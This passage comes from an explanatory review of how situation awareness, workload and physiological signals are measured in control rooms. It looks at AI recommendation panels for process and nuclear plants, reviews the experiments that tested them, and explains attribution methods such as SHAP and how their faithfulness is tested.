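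The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) treats knowing where to find information as part of situation awareness. While the operator keeps working with the screens visible, the experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. Operators who already know the answer should respond at once, those who know where to find it should take a little longer, and those who have lost track should take longest. But answering adds to the operator's workload, so slow answers may reflect workload more than poor awareness. Operators can usually postpone the question until they are ready, so SPAM tends to sample calmer moments. An operator with a language assistant could also pass the question to it, and the response time would then partly measure the assistant's performance.

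The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to judge themselves afterwards. In its common ten-item form, they rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), each on several seven-point items. The score is:

SART = U − (D − S)

An operator with totals of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. SART doesn't interrupt the operator's task and costs almost nothing, but operators cannot report what they failed to notice. At Milford Haven, an operator who believed the screen's indication that the outlet valve was open could have rated their understanding highly. The score also partly reflects workload, since higher demand lowers it even if the operator's knowledge is perfect. Operators can also give higher ratings after a good outcome.

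*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi, 2026) examines 14 reviews covering more than 477 studies and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. Most of the support comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). SAGAT showed the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies (94% of the 64 that followed its procedure closely), compared with 64% for SPAM. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or raised workload, but 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. SART scores mostly did not correlate with scores from either method.

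Endsley invented SAGAT, and the percentages probably overstate how well it works. Studies that find the expected difference are easier to publish, and Moens and colleagues report a separate criticism that Endsley's way of selecting results could exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. They also found little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results when repeated. The case against relying on SART alone is stronger, because it doesn't depend on SAGAT being excellent. If SART scores are unrelated to what people actually know, SART is measuring something other than awareness, probably confidence.

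Even a valid situation awareness score cannot replace a measure of performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. An operator may fully understand a fault but have no time to fix it, or may follow a correct suggestion without understanding it.

### Eyes, heart and brain

Physiological measures run continuously and need no questions, so they can show when workload rose. None of them responds to workload alone.

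| Measure | Usual change as workload rises | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Larger | A dimmer screen or room, excitement, stress |
| Blinks | Fewer and shorter | Watching something closely, even if it is easy |
| Fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) | Longer | Text or symbols that are hard to read |
| Heart rate variability | Lower | Stress, physical activity, changes in breathing |
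| EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) | More theta waves at the front of the head, fewer alpha waves towards the back | Eye movements, muscle tension, drowsiness |

Pupils differ in size from person to person, so researchers usually calculate the change from a resting baseline. Growth from 3.0 to 3.3 millimetres, for example, is a 10% increase, and light can easily produce a bigger change. If one interface is a dark dashboard and the other a white chat window, operators' pupils will tend to be larger with the dashboard even if both are equally demanding. In an alarm flood, a screen filling with bright symbols could shrink the pupils just as the work gets harder. Researchers therefore have to match the brightness of the displays, or measure each person's response to brightness alone and subtract it.

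*Measuring Human Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Kovesdi, Rice and colleagues, 2015) describes how Idaho National Laboratory planned to use eye tracking to evaluate new control room displays. It reports no trial results, but it shows what the method involves in a full-size control room. Nuclear operators walk between panels, so they need tracking glasses instead of a camera fixed below one monitor. The glasses are accurate to half a degree, which is about a fifth of an inch from 24 inches away, enough to identify a single indicator. From ten feet, it is about an inch, and researchers may only be able to say which panel the operator was looking at. Someone then has to match the gaze recording to the room, often frame by frame, for scenarios that can last hours. Some glasses also restrict side vision, which may change how operators search.

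To measure situation awareness, Kovesdi and colleagues planned to compare the attention each indicator received with its importance. If an indicator should get 20% of an operator's attention and gets 10%, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can help distinguish an operator who never looked at a reading from one who looked but misunderstood it, which a wrong SAGAT answer alone cannot do. But tracking where operators look measures the first level of awareness at best, since a person can stare at a number without taking it in.

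Heart rate variability is how much the time between successive heartbeats varies. A common score, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give a score of 54, while the steadier sequence 800, 810, 795 and 805 gives 12. In practice, the score requires minutes of data, so the measure suits a whole upset better than a single alarm.

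Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, used heart rate variability to measure the cognitive load of operators of Australia's electricity market, during both training scenarios and regular work. They rejected EEG because it requires attaching electrodes to the scalp and because movement adds noise to the signal. Measured load was higher during unexpected events than in normal operation. But operators also talked to each other far more during those events, and speech changes breathing, which changes heart rate variability, so some of the difference may have come from the conversation.

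The eye tracking in that study was more useful for finding the cause. Each operator had seven screens arranged for routine work. When something went wrong, operators looked back and forth between distant screens and had to search for procedures among hundreds of Word documents. A workload score could have shown that the event was demanding, but not that the screen layout was making it worse.

EEG records voltage changes many times a second, and software splits the signal into frequency bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 13). Researchers turn the strength of these bands into a workload index, often calibrating it for each person on easy and hard tasks. EEG tracks rapid changes in workload better than heart rate variability does, but it works better for seated participants in a simulator than for operators who move around.

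### Pupils in the refinery study

Noah and Rothrock (2015), in *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload*, compared pupil size with NASA-TLX in 48 control room operators from an oil refinery. Each operator watched a simulated crude oil process in two nine-minute scenarios and clicked on gauges that had changed state. A second task on another monitor kept them busy. The easier scenario averaged 28 abnormal events and the harder one 47. Average pupil size was larger in the harder scenario, but NASA-TLX scores did not differ. Noah and Rothrock concluded that pupil size was the more sensitive measure.

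The participants were working operators, which is rare, but the statistics are weaker than the conclusion suggests. The test for pupil size is F(1,448) = 705.94. The second number in brackets depends on the number of separate observations, and with 48 operators, a simple comparison between scenarios could reach 47 at most. The test therefore seems to have counted points in time as if they were separate people, which makes almost any gap between two average curves look overwhelming. The paper also does not mention correcting for screen brightness, though more gauges changed in the harder scenario.

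NASA-TLX did show higher workload for whichever scenario came first (p = 0.011), and pupil size followed the same pattern. Blinking is harder to interpret. Operators blinked more in the opening minutes, which Noah and Rothrock took as a sign of stress while people got oriented, but Kovesdi and colleagues list more blinking as a sign of lower workload.

A later study at Virginia Tech found almost the opposite. In it, 45 students looked for out-of-range readings on a simulated nuclear plant display, checking either one or two targets (or groups of readings) at a time. NASA-TLX scores rose with the heavier load, but pupil size did not change significantly. Across the trials, higher ratings went with slightly smaller pupils (a correlation of −0.19), whereas the theory predicts larger ones. The students also made more fixations and looked at the relevant readings for longer under the heavier load,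 but they had more readings to look at. They had little at stake and worked in three-minute blocks, so the study does not overturn the refinery result. But together the two studies give no reason to prefer pupil size to NASA-TLX in general.

### When the measures disagree

Workload measures often disagree, and none is accurate enough to be the standard for checking the others. Scores on the two questionnaires in the typing experiment correlated at only 0.23. Matthews et al. (2019) suggest that ratings may describe how operators see themselves, which is only loosely related to brain activity. If so, a questionnaire and an EEG can both work properly and still produce different results.

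Pupil size and workload ratings may also cover different stretches of time. An operator who has fifty quiet minutes followed by ten frantic ones has a moderate average workload and a very high peak. Pupil size can show the peak, but nobody knows how much weight an operator gives it when filling in a single rating at the end. If pupils dilate but ratings don't change, a researcher should first rule out a change in brightness as the cause, then look for a short burst of work that the rating might not reflect. If neither explains the difference, the effect on workload is uncertain.

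When workload ratings disagree with performance measures, the disagreement is often informative. If operators handle upsets equally well with two interfaces but rate one as much harder, they are probably putting in extra effort to keep up with that one and will have less to spare when a second fault arrives.

A researcher who records many measures can nearly always find one that favours the new interface. With five independent measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one shows a difference where none exists is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers can prevent this by naming the main measure before the trial and using the others only to help explain the result.

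Lower workload is an improvement only if the operator still knows what is happening. Too much work can harm performance, but so can too little, because attention drifts, as it did in the simulated four-hour nuclear shift. Hart notes that watching for rare signals can produce very high workload ratings, even though the task appears to demand little. An interface that leaves the operator with little to do but watch could therefore make the job both duller and more tiring.

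Workload can also fall because the operator has stopped doing part of the job. Afzal and colleagues list ways people cope with too much information, including skipping some of it, filtering it and accepting less precision. An operator who starts ignoring every alarm from one section of the plant, or stops checking an AI system's diagnoses, may report an easier shift and show calmer physiological signals. To tell this apart from a real improvement, researchers need to measure situation awareness in the same trial and include cases where the system is wrong.

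## Alarms, procedures and recommendations on the control room screen

Control room designers had to choose how to display alarms and where to put written procedures long before anyone proposed adding AI. Both choices affect how much an operator has to search before acting, and a panel that recommends the next step is meant to reduce that searching further. The formaldehyde plant experiment provides most of the evidence in this section because it compared all three changes on one simulator.

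### One experiment, several papers

In *Experiment data*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Each group's display differed from the previous group's in one feature.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked | Paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked | Paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked | Screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked | Screen | Yes |

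The ranked lists showed alarms in yellow, orange or red for low, medium or high priority, while group 1 saw every alarm in white. The simulated plant has 80 alarms, each with a written procedure. They include some nuisance alarms that the researchers added on purpose.

All participants dealt with the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol storage tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops and the tank could implode. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself fails, and the participant has to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, the cooling failure with the alarm flood, the participant also has to call a supervisor. Because the hardest fault always came last, differences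 between the faults may partly reflect practice or fatigue.

Participants were 25 years old on average. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few PhD candidates and professors. None of the papers reports including a working control room operator. Participants received 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. An experienced operator may already know which alarm matters and where to find its procedure, so may gain less from these aids.

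Participants wore a smartwatch and eye-tracking glasses. The simulator logged how soon they took manual control (reaction time) and how soon they set the correct value (response time). During each fault, researchers asked them three questions aloud about the situation. Afterwards, participants completed the NASA-TLX and SART questionnaires and rated the displays.

Several papers analyse this dataset, including one by Abbas and colleagues and *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025). Both compare people who had screen procedures with people who had the same procedures plus the AI panel, which matches groups 3 and 4. The reported numbers vary slightly, and Abbas and colleagues give a total of 47 participants although their two groups add up to 48. Agreement between these papers isn't replication, because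 their data come from the same people in the same sessions.

### How the panel arrives at a recommendation

The recommendation panel uses an influence diagram, a probabilistic network that scores each action by its expected utility. The tank faults show how a sensor reading leads to an instruction.

The software first looks for readings that don't fit together. When the automatic control is on and working, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour, so a much lower sensor reading conflicts with the control's status. The software resolves this conflict by changing the diagram's "fault" entry to "control valve failure", which makes a low flow the expected result.

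Next, it forecasts what the fault will do to the tank. Pressure follows from the gas law:

P = *m*RT / (MV)

Here *m* is the mass of gas in the tank, *V* the volume it fills, *T* its temperature, *M* its molar mass and *R* a constant. The diagram uses ranges instead of exact numbers, so its designers took 25 sample values from each range of mass and volume, calculated the pressures and counted how many fell into each pressure range. If 80% of the results fell into the lowest range, for example, that range has a probability of 0.8 in the diagram. The software repeats such calculations to forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

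It then compares possible actions by the accidents they might lead to. The designers gave each accident a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. In the first fault, the best-scoring action is to switch off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The panel displays the reinforcement learning model's recommendation of 5.6 because it is within this range.

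The software keeps checking whether its diagnosis still fits. In the second fault, its first diagnosis is again a control valve problem. Ten seconds later the flow is still too low, so the software changes the diagnosis to a failed nitrogen supply and recommends the backup, which takes two minutes to start. A participant who acted immediately on the first suggestion would have been adjusting the flow when the supply had failed.

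The designers judged it infeasible to model the whole plant this way, and for the third fault they built a smaller diagram for that fault alone. The experiment therefore tested advice about problems the designers had anticipated. The papers also describe no scenarios with deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught a lasting error.

### Ranking the alarms

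Ranking alarms saves the operator from working out which to deal with first. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that participants in group 1, who had no ranking, chose an alarm by trial and error, and some worked through the wrong procedure before going back to find the right one. They opened more plant diagrams than they needed, acknowledged more alarms than the other groups and took longer to react and respond. The paper gives no figures for these differences.

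The numbers published in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) are participants' ratings. After each fault, participants rated how much the display had helped them tell the alarms' priorities apart, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Group 1's averages for the three faults were 2.81, 2.67 and 2.19, and group 2's were 4.38, 4.33 and 4.14. All three differences were statistically significant. Low ratings from group 1 were almost inevitable, though, because its display didn't show alarm priorities. The result confirms that people noticed the colours and found them useful, but it gives little evidence of whether they handled the plant better.

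Groups 1 and 2 had the same paper booklet of procedures, but in the second fault, group 1 rated it 4.05 and group 2 rated it 4.57 (p = 0.04). Amazu and colleagues suggest that a procedure is harder to use when the alarms are unranked. This is plausible because the booklet is organised by alarm, so a reader who picks the wrong alarm will turn to the wrong page. But the evidence is weak, because the difference did not appear in the other two faults, and one false positive among nine comparisons of procedure ratings would not be surprising.

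Ranking adds little work for operators, who have only three colours to learn. Designers have the extra work of setting the priorities in advance, and they may get them wrong for combinations of faults they didn't foresee. Ranking also did not keep participants' attention on the important alarm. In the third fault, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but they all kept dealing with the other alarms as they came in.

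Colour can also cause mistakes. One participant who was trying to close a plant diagram pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, which was blue like the close button.

### Procedures on paper and on screen

An operator using a paper procedure has to look away from the plant, find the right page and keep their place. The booklet in the experiment had a table of contents and yellow tabs for the plant sections. On the screen, participants clicked on a plant section and then on an alarm, and the steps appeared beside the alarm list. Both versions used the same format for the wording, with troubleshooting first, then the control action, then a check that it had worked.

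Participants did not find the screen version more helpful.

| Average rating of the procedures (1–5) | Paper, ranked alarms (group 2) | Screen, ranked alarms (group 3) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 4.33 | 4.23 | 0.51 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 4.57 | 4.15 | 0.06 |
| Cooling fails, alarm flood | 3.48 | 3.32 | 0.88 |

Paper scored slightly higher each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 21 people per group, this analysis could have missed a modest advantage for either format. The ratings also don't show which format was faster or led to fewer errors.

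The screen version may have helped so little because participants still had to do the hardest part of the search themselves. They had to read the alarm's code, such as PAL01 for low tank pressure, and find it in another list. Some misread the code and opened the wrong procedure. Amazu and colleagues recommend letting operators open a procedure by double-clicking its alarm, which would remove this step. Other problems came from the instructions themselves. Some told participants to wait without saying how long, and others sent them to a second procedure halfway through the first.

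Helping operators find the right procedure may matter more than the format. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the correct procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%, and the students reported a lower workload. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected a loss of understanding like the one the formaldehyde researchers later reported.

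### Adding a recommendation

The AI panel takes over most of the search. It displays the probable fault and only the steps that apply at that moment, whereas the full procedure also includes the troubleshooting. But the operator also has to watch the panel and decide whether to believe it.

**Performance.** The researchers compared reaction and response times for 21 people with the panel and 21 without it. Those with the panel were significantly faster in both tank faults, but the groups did not differ significantly in the third fault, which involved the alarm flood. The panel group was probably faster partly because the panel could identify a fault before any alarm sounded.

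Abbas and colleagues also graded overall performance, but they based the grades on speed. They called the fastest quarter of participants "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor", so a person could bring the plant back safely and still count as poor. Recovery and final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups, though the researchers did not test these differences for significance. They also contradict themselves on overall performance, reporting that it was better without the panel in their results section and better with it in their discussion. The panel made people quicker to act in the simpler faults, but there is no good evidence that it made accidents less likely.

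Total workload scores on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six subscales, only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with the panel. The researchers took this as a sign of reduced workload, but work can be less frustrating and still just as demanding.

The physiological results are also mixed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed 41 people, 21 of whom had the panel, and adjusted each measure for its level before the first critical alarm or during breaks.

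| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter, first fault (mm) | 3.63 | 3.30 | 0.0029 (all faults) |
| Pupil diameter, second fault (mm) | 3.50 | 3.31 | |
| Pupil diameter, third fault (mm) | 3.62 | 3.31 | |
| Pulse, first fault (beats per minute) | 82.7 | 74.2 | 0.148 (all faults) |
| Skin temperature, first fault (°C) | 31.3 | 32.1 | 0.633 (all faults) |

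Electrodermal activity, which rises with sweating, did not differ significantly in any of the three faults either.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the smaller pupils strong evidence of a lower cognitive load, but there are reasons to be more cautious. Their test has 84 residual degrees of freedom for 41 participants, so they seem to have counted repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, as in the refinery study. The researchers designed the faults to be increasingly difficult, but pupil size did not vary significantly between them (p = 0.768). If pupil size reflected workload in this experiment, pupils should have been larger during the alarm flood. The panel also changed where people looked, so screen brightness may account for some of the difference.

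**Situation awareness.** The groups did not differ significantly on SART, in which participants rate their own awareness. On the spoken questions, people with the panel scored lower overall. They scored significantly lower on the question about noticing and the one about anticipating, but the groups did not differ significantly on the question about understanding.

This is the most important drawback the experiment found, but the comparison was not entirely fair. For the first question, participants without the panel had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while those with the panel had to say what the AI system was about. Researchers put this question to the panel group as early as the second minute, and to the other group at about the sixth. The researchers also scored the answers themselves, from 1 to 5, knowing which display each participant had.

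The third question is more informative because its wording was the same for everyone, although the timing still differed between the groups. After participants had acted, researchers asked what they thought would now change in the plant, and why. People who had followed the panel gave poorer answers. This result fits the logs, in which people with the panel opened fewer diagrams of the plant. They could find the right valve setting without looking at much else, so they had less information to use when explaining what the setting would do.

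Abbas and colleagues' abstract states that the panel increased awareness. Their own group comparison shows the opposite, with lower scores on every awareness questionnaire.

Many participants barely used the panel. Amazu and colleagues observed that some did not notice its suggestions, others skipped steps, and many preferred the full procedures on the screen next to it. Some turned to the panel only when they realised they were running out of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, because the panel gave a shortened version of the same instructions. They then tended to give up on the panel. The group averages therefore describe the effect of having the panel available, which may be quite different from the effect of following it.

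### What the correlations add

Abbas and colleagues also looked for correlations between measures across participants. Participants who kept closer to the AI's suggested values tended to score higher on the spoken awareness questions, as did those who rated the system as more explainable. This seems to contradict the group comparison, in which participants with the panel had lower awareness.

Both can be true. A participant who understands the plant well may find it easier to understand a suggestion, carry it out precisely and then answer questions about it. In that case, the participant follows the advice closely because they understand the plant, and making a weaker participant follow it more closely would not improve their awareness. The group comparison is better evidence of what the panel does, because the researchers decided who received the panel but not who would follow it.

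The correlations are also fragile. Abbas and colleagues highlighted those above 0.4, which is about the smallest value that reaches statistical significance with 25 people. They had more than 30 measures. Even 30 would make 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would pass a 5% test by chance if none of the measures were related. They describe it as surprising that people who thought the AI added to their workload also reacted faster and faced fewer alarms. This could mean that following the panel takes effort and improves performance, or it could be a chance result.

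### Looking at the situation first

After watching participants use the panel, Amazu and colleagues recommended that operators use their own judgement first and open the AI system's suggestion if they need it, instead of being shown it immediately. The formaldehyde experiment did not test this arrangement, but an online study in the United States tested a related one.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 90 novices who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten cases, they looked at six charts of a proposed landing and decided whether to go ahead. After seeing whether the AI agreed, they made a final decision.

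Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice on the landing. The groups differed in how much they knew about the conditions. A third of them saw only the charts. Another third first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry. The rest saw the same information and had to answer a question about each item.

In the first experiment the AI was always right, so a decision that matched its advice was correct. Before seeing the advice, people who had seen the conditions made matching decisions in about 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not (p = 0.0001). After seeing the advice, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. Knowing the conditions made no significant difference to the final decision, because people without that knowledge could follow the AI's advice.

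In the second experiment the AI was right in only 60% of cases. When it was wrong, people who knew more about the conditions were less likely to end up agreeing with it (p = 0.0006). Those who had answered questions still accepted wrong advice in about 40% of cases, but this was a clear reduction in over-reliance. Across all cases, the effect on final agreement was not significant (p = 0.08), which is unsurprising because the overall figure combines right and wrong advice.

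The experiment doesn't show whether operators should assess the situation before they see a recommendation, because it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, and only some participants could see the weather. They may have caught more errors because they had this information, regardless of when they saw it. A test of order would give everyone the same information, but show it to some people before the recommendation and to others afterwards.

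Srivastava and colleagues also tried to make people engage more with the proposal itself by having them mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain. This had no significant effect on their decisions in either experiment, so extra activity alone does not seem to help much.

Participants reported more mental demand and effort in both experiments when they knew the conditions, although they had no time limit. In the reactor example, an operator with eight minutes to decide would have to make the same assessment between alarms. The study also measures "shared situation awareness" by how often the person and the AI agree, but the two can agree without either understanding much. The study is therefore stronger evidence about decisions than about awareness.

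### A nuclear display that follows the operator's steps

Designers can also put the evidence and the recommendation on one screen and arrange them in the order in which an operator reasons. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes such a display, meant to help operators choose the right procedure in an abnormal event. Its design starts from the decision ladder, the engineer Jens Rasmussen's model of the steps between noticing an alert and choosing an action. A system that gives only a diagnosis skips the middle steps, where operators compare possible causes and check them against the state of the plant.

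The display has seven areas. Two are navigation bars, and the others take the operator through the diagnosis:

- The probable fault and its procedure number appear in a yellow panel. Clicking on it brings up the alternatives, with a confidence level for each.
- A colour-coded panel shows how much time remains before the reactor trips, meaning that it shuts down automatically.
- A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, orange or yellow.
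- A table shows whether the plant meets each of the procedure's written entry conditions, and a warning appears if a sensor seems faulty.
- A shared panel shows the readings and trend graphs for whatever the operator has selected.

Some of these features address problems that the formaldehyde participants had. A button beside the diagnosis opens the matching procedure, so operators don't have to look up the alarm code. The table of entry conditions lets operators check the AI against the procedure, whereas the formaldehyde participants had two sets of instructions and no easy way to reconcile them. The sensor warning could stop an operator from mistaking a broken thermometer's reading for a real change in temperature.

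But the layout puts the AI's answer first. Operators see the most probable fault at a glance and have to click to see the alternatives, so they may use the evidence mainly to confirm a conclusion they have already read. During an alarm flood, they may not click at all. Cho and Lee hide the details to reduce the burden on operators, and showing everything at once could well be worse.

No operators have tested the display yet, so Cho and Lee's statements that it reduces cognitive load and strengthens situation awareness describe design aims. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

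## How explanations are produced and shown

Cho and Lee's nuclear display colours the plant systems that contributed most to a diagnosis. To choose the colours, software has to calculate how much each reading contributed, which is difficult when the model is a neural network. An operator may also want to know more than what contributed to the diagnosis.

### Five questions an operator might ask

The examples in this table are invented.

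| Question | Kind of explanation | Example for the formaldehyde reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Why this alert? | Feature attribution | Cooling flow added 0.40 to the fault probability and temperature added 0.20 |
| What would have changed it? | Counterfactual | With a cooling flow of 5 instead of 3, the system would not have diagnosed a cooling failure |
| How does this reading affect the output in general? | Partial dependence | A curve of average fault probability against cooling flow |
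| What would the system conclude if I changed this reading? | What-if simulation | The operator types in a lower temperature and sees a new fault probability |
| Which actions are safe? | Picture of all the options | A band of feed rates that keep the reactor below its temperature limit |

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) built the first four into tools for checking cyberattack alerts on drones. These four all describe the model, while the fifth describes the plant or the traffic and so can be useful even if the operator knows nothing about the model.

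Software produces a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the readings that would give a different output. Nguyen and colleagues' software stays within the ranges in the training data and shows each change as an old value and a new one. They treat the result as evidence about the diagnosis, not as a recommendation, but an operator could easily confuse the two. Even if the system would not have diagnosed a cooling failure at a lower temperature, lowering the temperature would not necessarily repair the cooling. One alert may also have several counterfactuals, and showing only one can make the other readings look irrelevant.

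To draw a partial dependence curve, software sets one reading to the same value in many past cases and averages the model's outputs, then repeats this for other values. The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose raising the feed rate increases the fault probability from 0.2 to 0.4 during start-up and reduces it from 0.4 to 0.2 in normal running. If half the cases come from each, the curve is flat at 0.3, and an operator during a start-up would wrongly conclude that the feed rate doesn't matter.

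A what-if tool lets operators test their own ideas, but it recalculates only the model's output. If an operator lowers the temperature in the tool, the pressure stays the same, although the two would change together in the plant. Grid engineers, by contrast, try out remedies in simulations that calculate how the network itself would respond.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The readings are the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's prediction and its base value, which is its average output when it has none of the readings. The share of reading *i* is:

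φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of readings, and the sum runs over every group S of readings that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. S contains |S| readings, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those readings. The second bracket is the change in that output when reading *i* is added to S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the readings in S come before *i*. SHAP thus adds the readings in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

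Suppose reading A is the cooling flow and reading B is the reactor temperature. The predicted fault probability is 0.10 with neither reading, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.70 with both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

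The two shares add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up a share for each reading, only this one satisfies three conditions, including that the shares sum to the prediction and that a reading's share does not fall if the model changes so that the reading contributes more.

The shares do not show how the two readings interact. Alone, A raises the probability by 0.30 and B raises it by 0.10, a total of 0.40. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both readings, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An operator who sees two bars on a chart cannot tell that a third of the rise came from the combination.

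Most models require a value for every input, so to compute a prediction "without a reading", software usually fills the gap with values from past cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two ways to choose these values. One draws on past cases regardless of the other readings, and the other uses only cases that match the remaining readings. The two methods give the same shares only if the readings are independent, which they rarely are in a plant. The first method may run the model on a reactor with no cooling and a normal temperature, a state that hardly ever occurs.

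The number of groups doubles with every extra reading. With 20 readings, each share requires 524,288 comparisons, so software often works from a sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated this sampling on the same models and inputs and found that the top-ranked features often changed, even when the model was confident. For one rejected loan application, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, the current account and credit history in the second. A control-room display could likewise highlight different sensors from one minute to the next when nothing in the plant had changed. The calculation can also be slow. One run in the study took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each, although Lundberg and Lee describe faster versions for particular types of model.

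### What the shares do not show

A reading can have a large share without revealing the physical cause. Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, used SHAP on a model that detects fouling in the cooling-water system of the Salem nuclear plant, where grass and debris from the river block the condenser tubes. The model was right in about 89% of test cases. Both high and low temperatures at one motor bearing could make the model more likely to diagnose fouling, because that temperature follows the seasons. Plant engineers consider the motor current a major sign of fouling, but it had little influence on the model because it sometimes rises and sometimes falls during fouling. The shares helped the researchers understand the model but would have been unreliable for diagnosing the pump.

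The shares SHAP assigns to each input don't show whether the model is right, since they add up to the prediction whether it is correct or not. If a broken thermometer reads far too high, SHAP may give temperature the largest share, which would accurately explain why the model made its mistake.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that SHAP can misrepresent which inputs matter to the model's own output. One of their examples has two inputs that are each on or off. The output is 1 whenever the first input is on. When the first is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if the second is also off. With both on, the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, yet SHAP gives it a share of 0 and gives the second a share of 0.25. Adding the first input before the second raises the expected output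 from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out.

Létoffé and colleagues built this model to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. SHAP measures how far each input moves the average output, not which input determined the output. But an operator who sees that a reading has a share of zero will probably stop looking at it. Létoffé and colleagues propose calculating Shapley values from whether a group of inputs guarantees the output.

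Other attribution methods make different assumptions and often give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs for the same prediction was below 0.5. Two suppliers could therefore sell displays that highlight different sensors for the same diagnosis from the same model.

### Faithfulness and the deletion test

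An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Software trained on human-written explanations can write very plausible reasons with no guarantee that they match the model's calculation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

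Researchers can't observe a neural network's reasoning directly, so they often use a deletion test. They replace the top-ranked readings with typical values and measure how far the prediction falls. If the explanation has picked out the readings that the model depends on, the fall should be large. Nguyen and colleagues replace the top reading, then the top two, and so on up to five, and average the falls:

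Δₖ = p(original readings) − average p(top *k* readings replaced)

Score = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

In the two-sensor example, an explanation that ranks A first scores higher on this test than one that ranks B first. Replacing A's reading lowers the prediction from 0.70 to 0.20, a fall of 0.50, and replacing both readings lowers it to 0.10, a fall of 0.60. The score is the average of the two falls, 0.55. If the explanation ranks B first, the falls are 0.30 and 0.60, and the score is 0.45.

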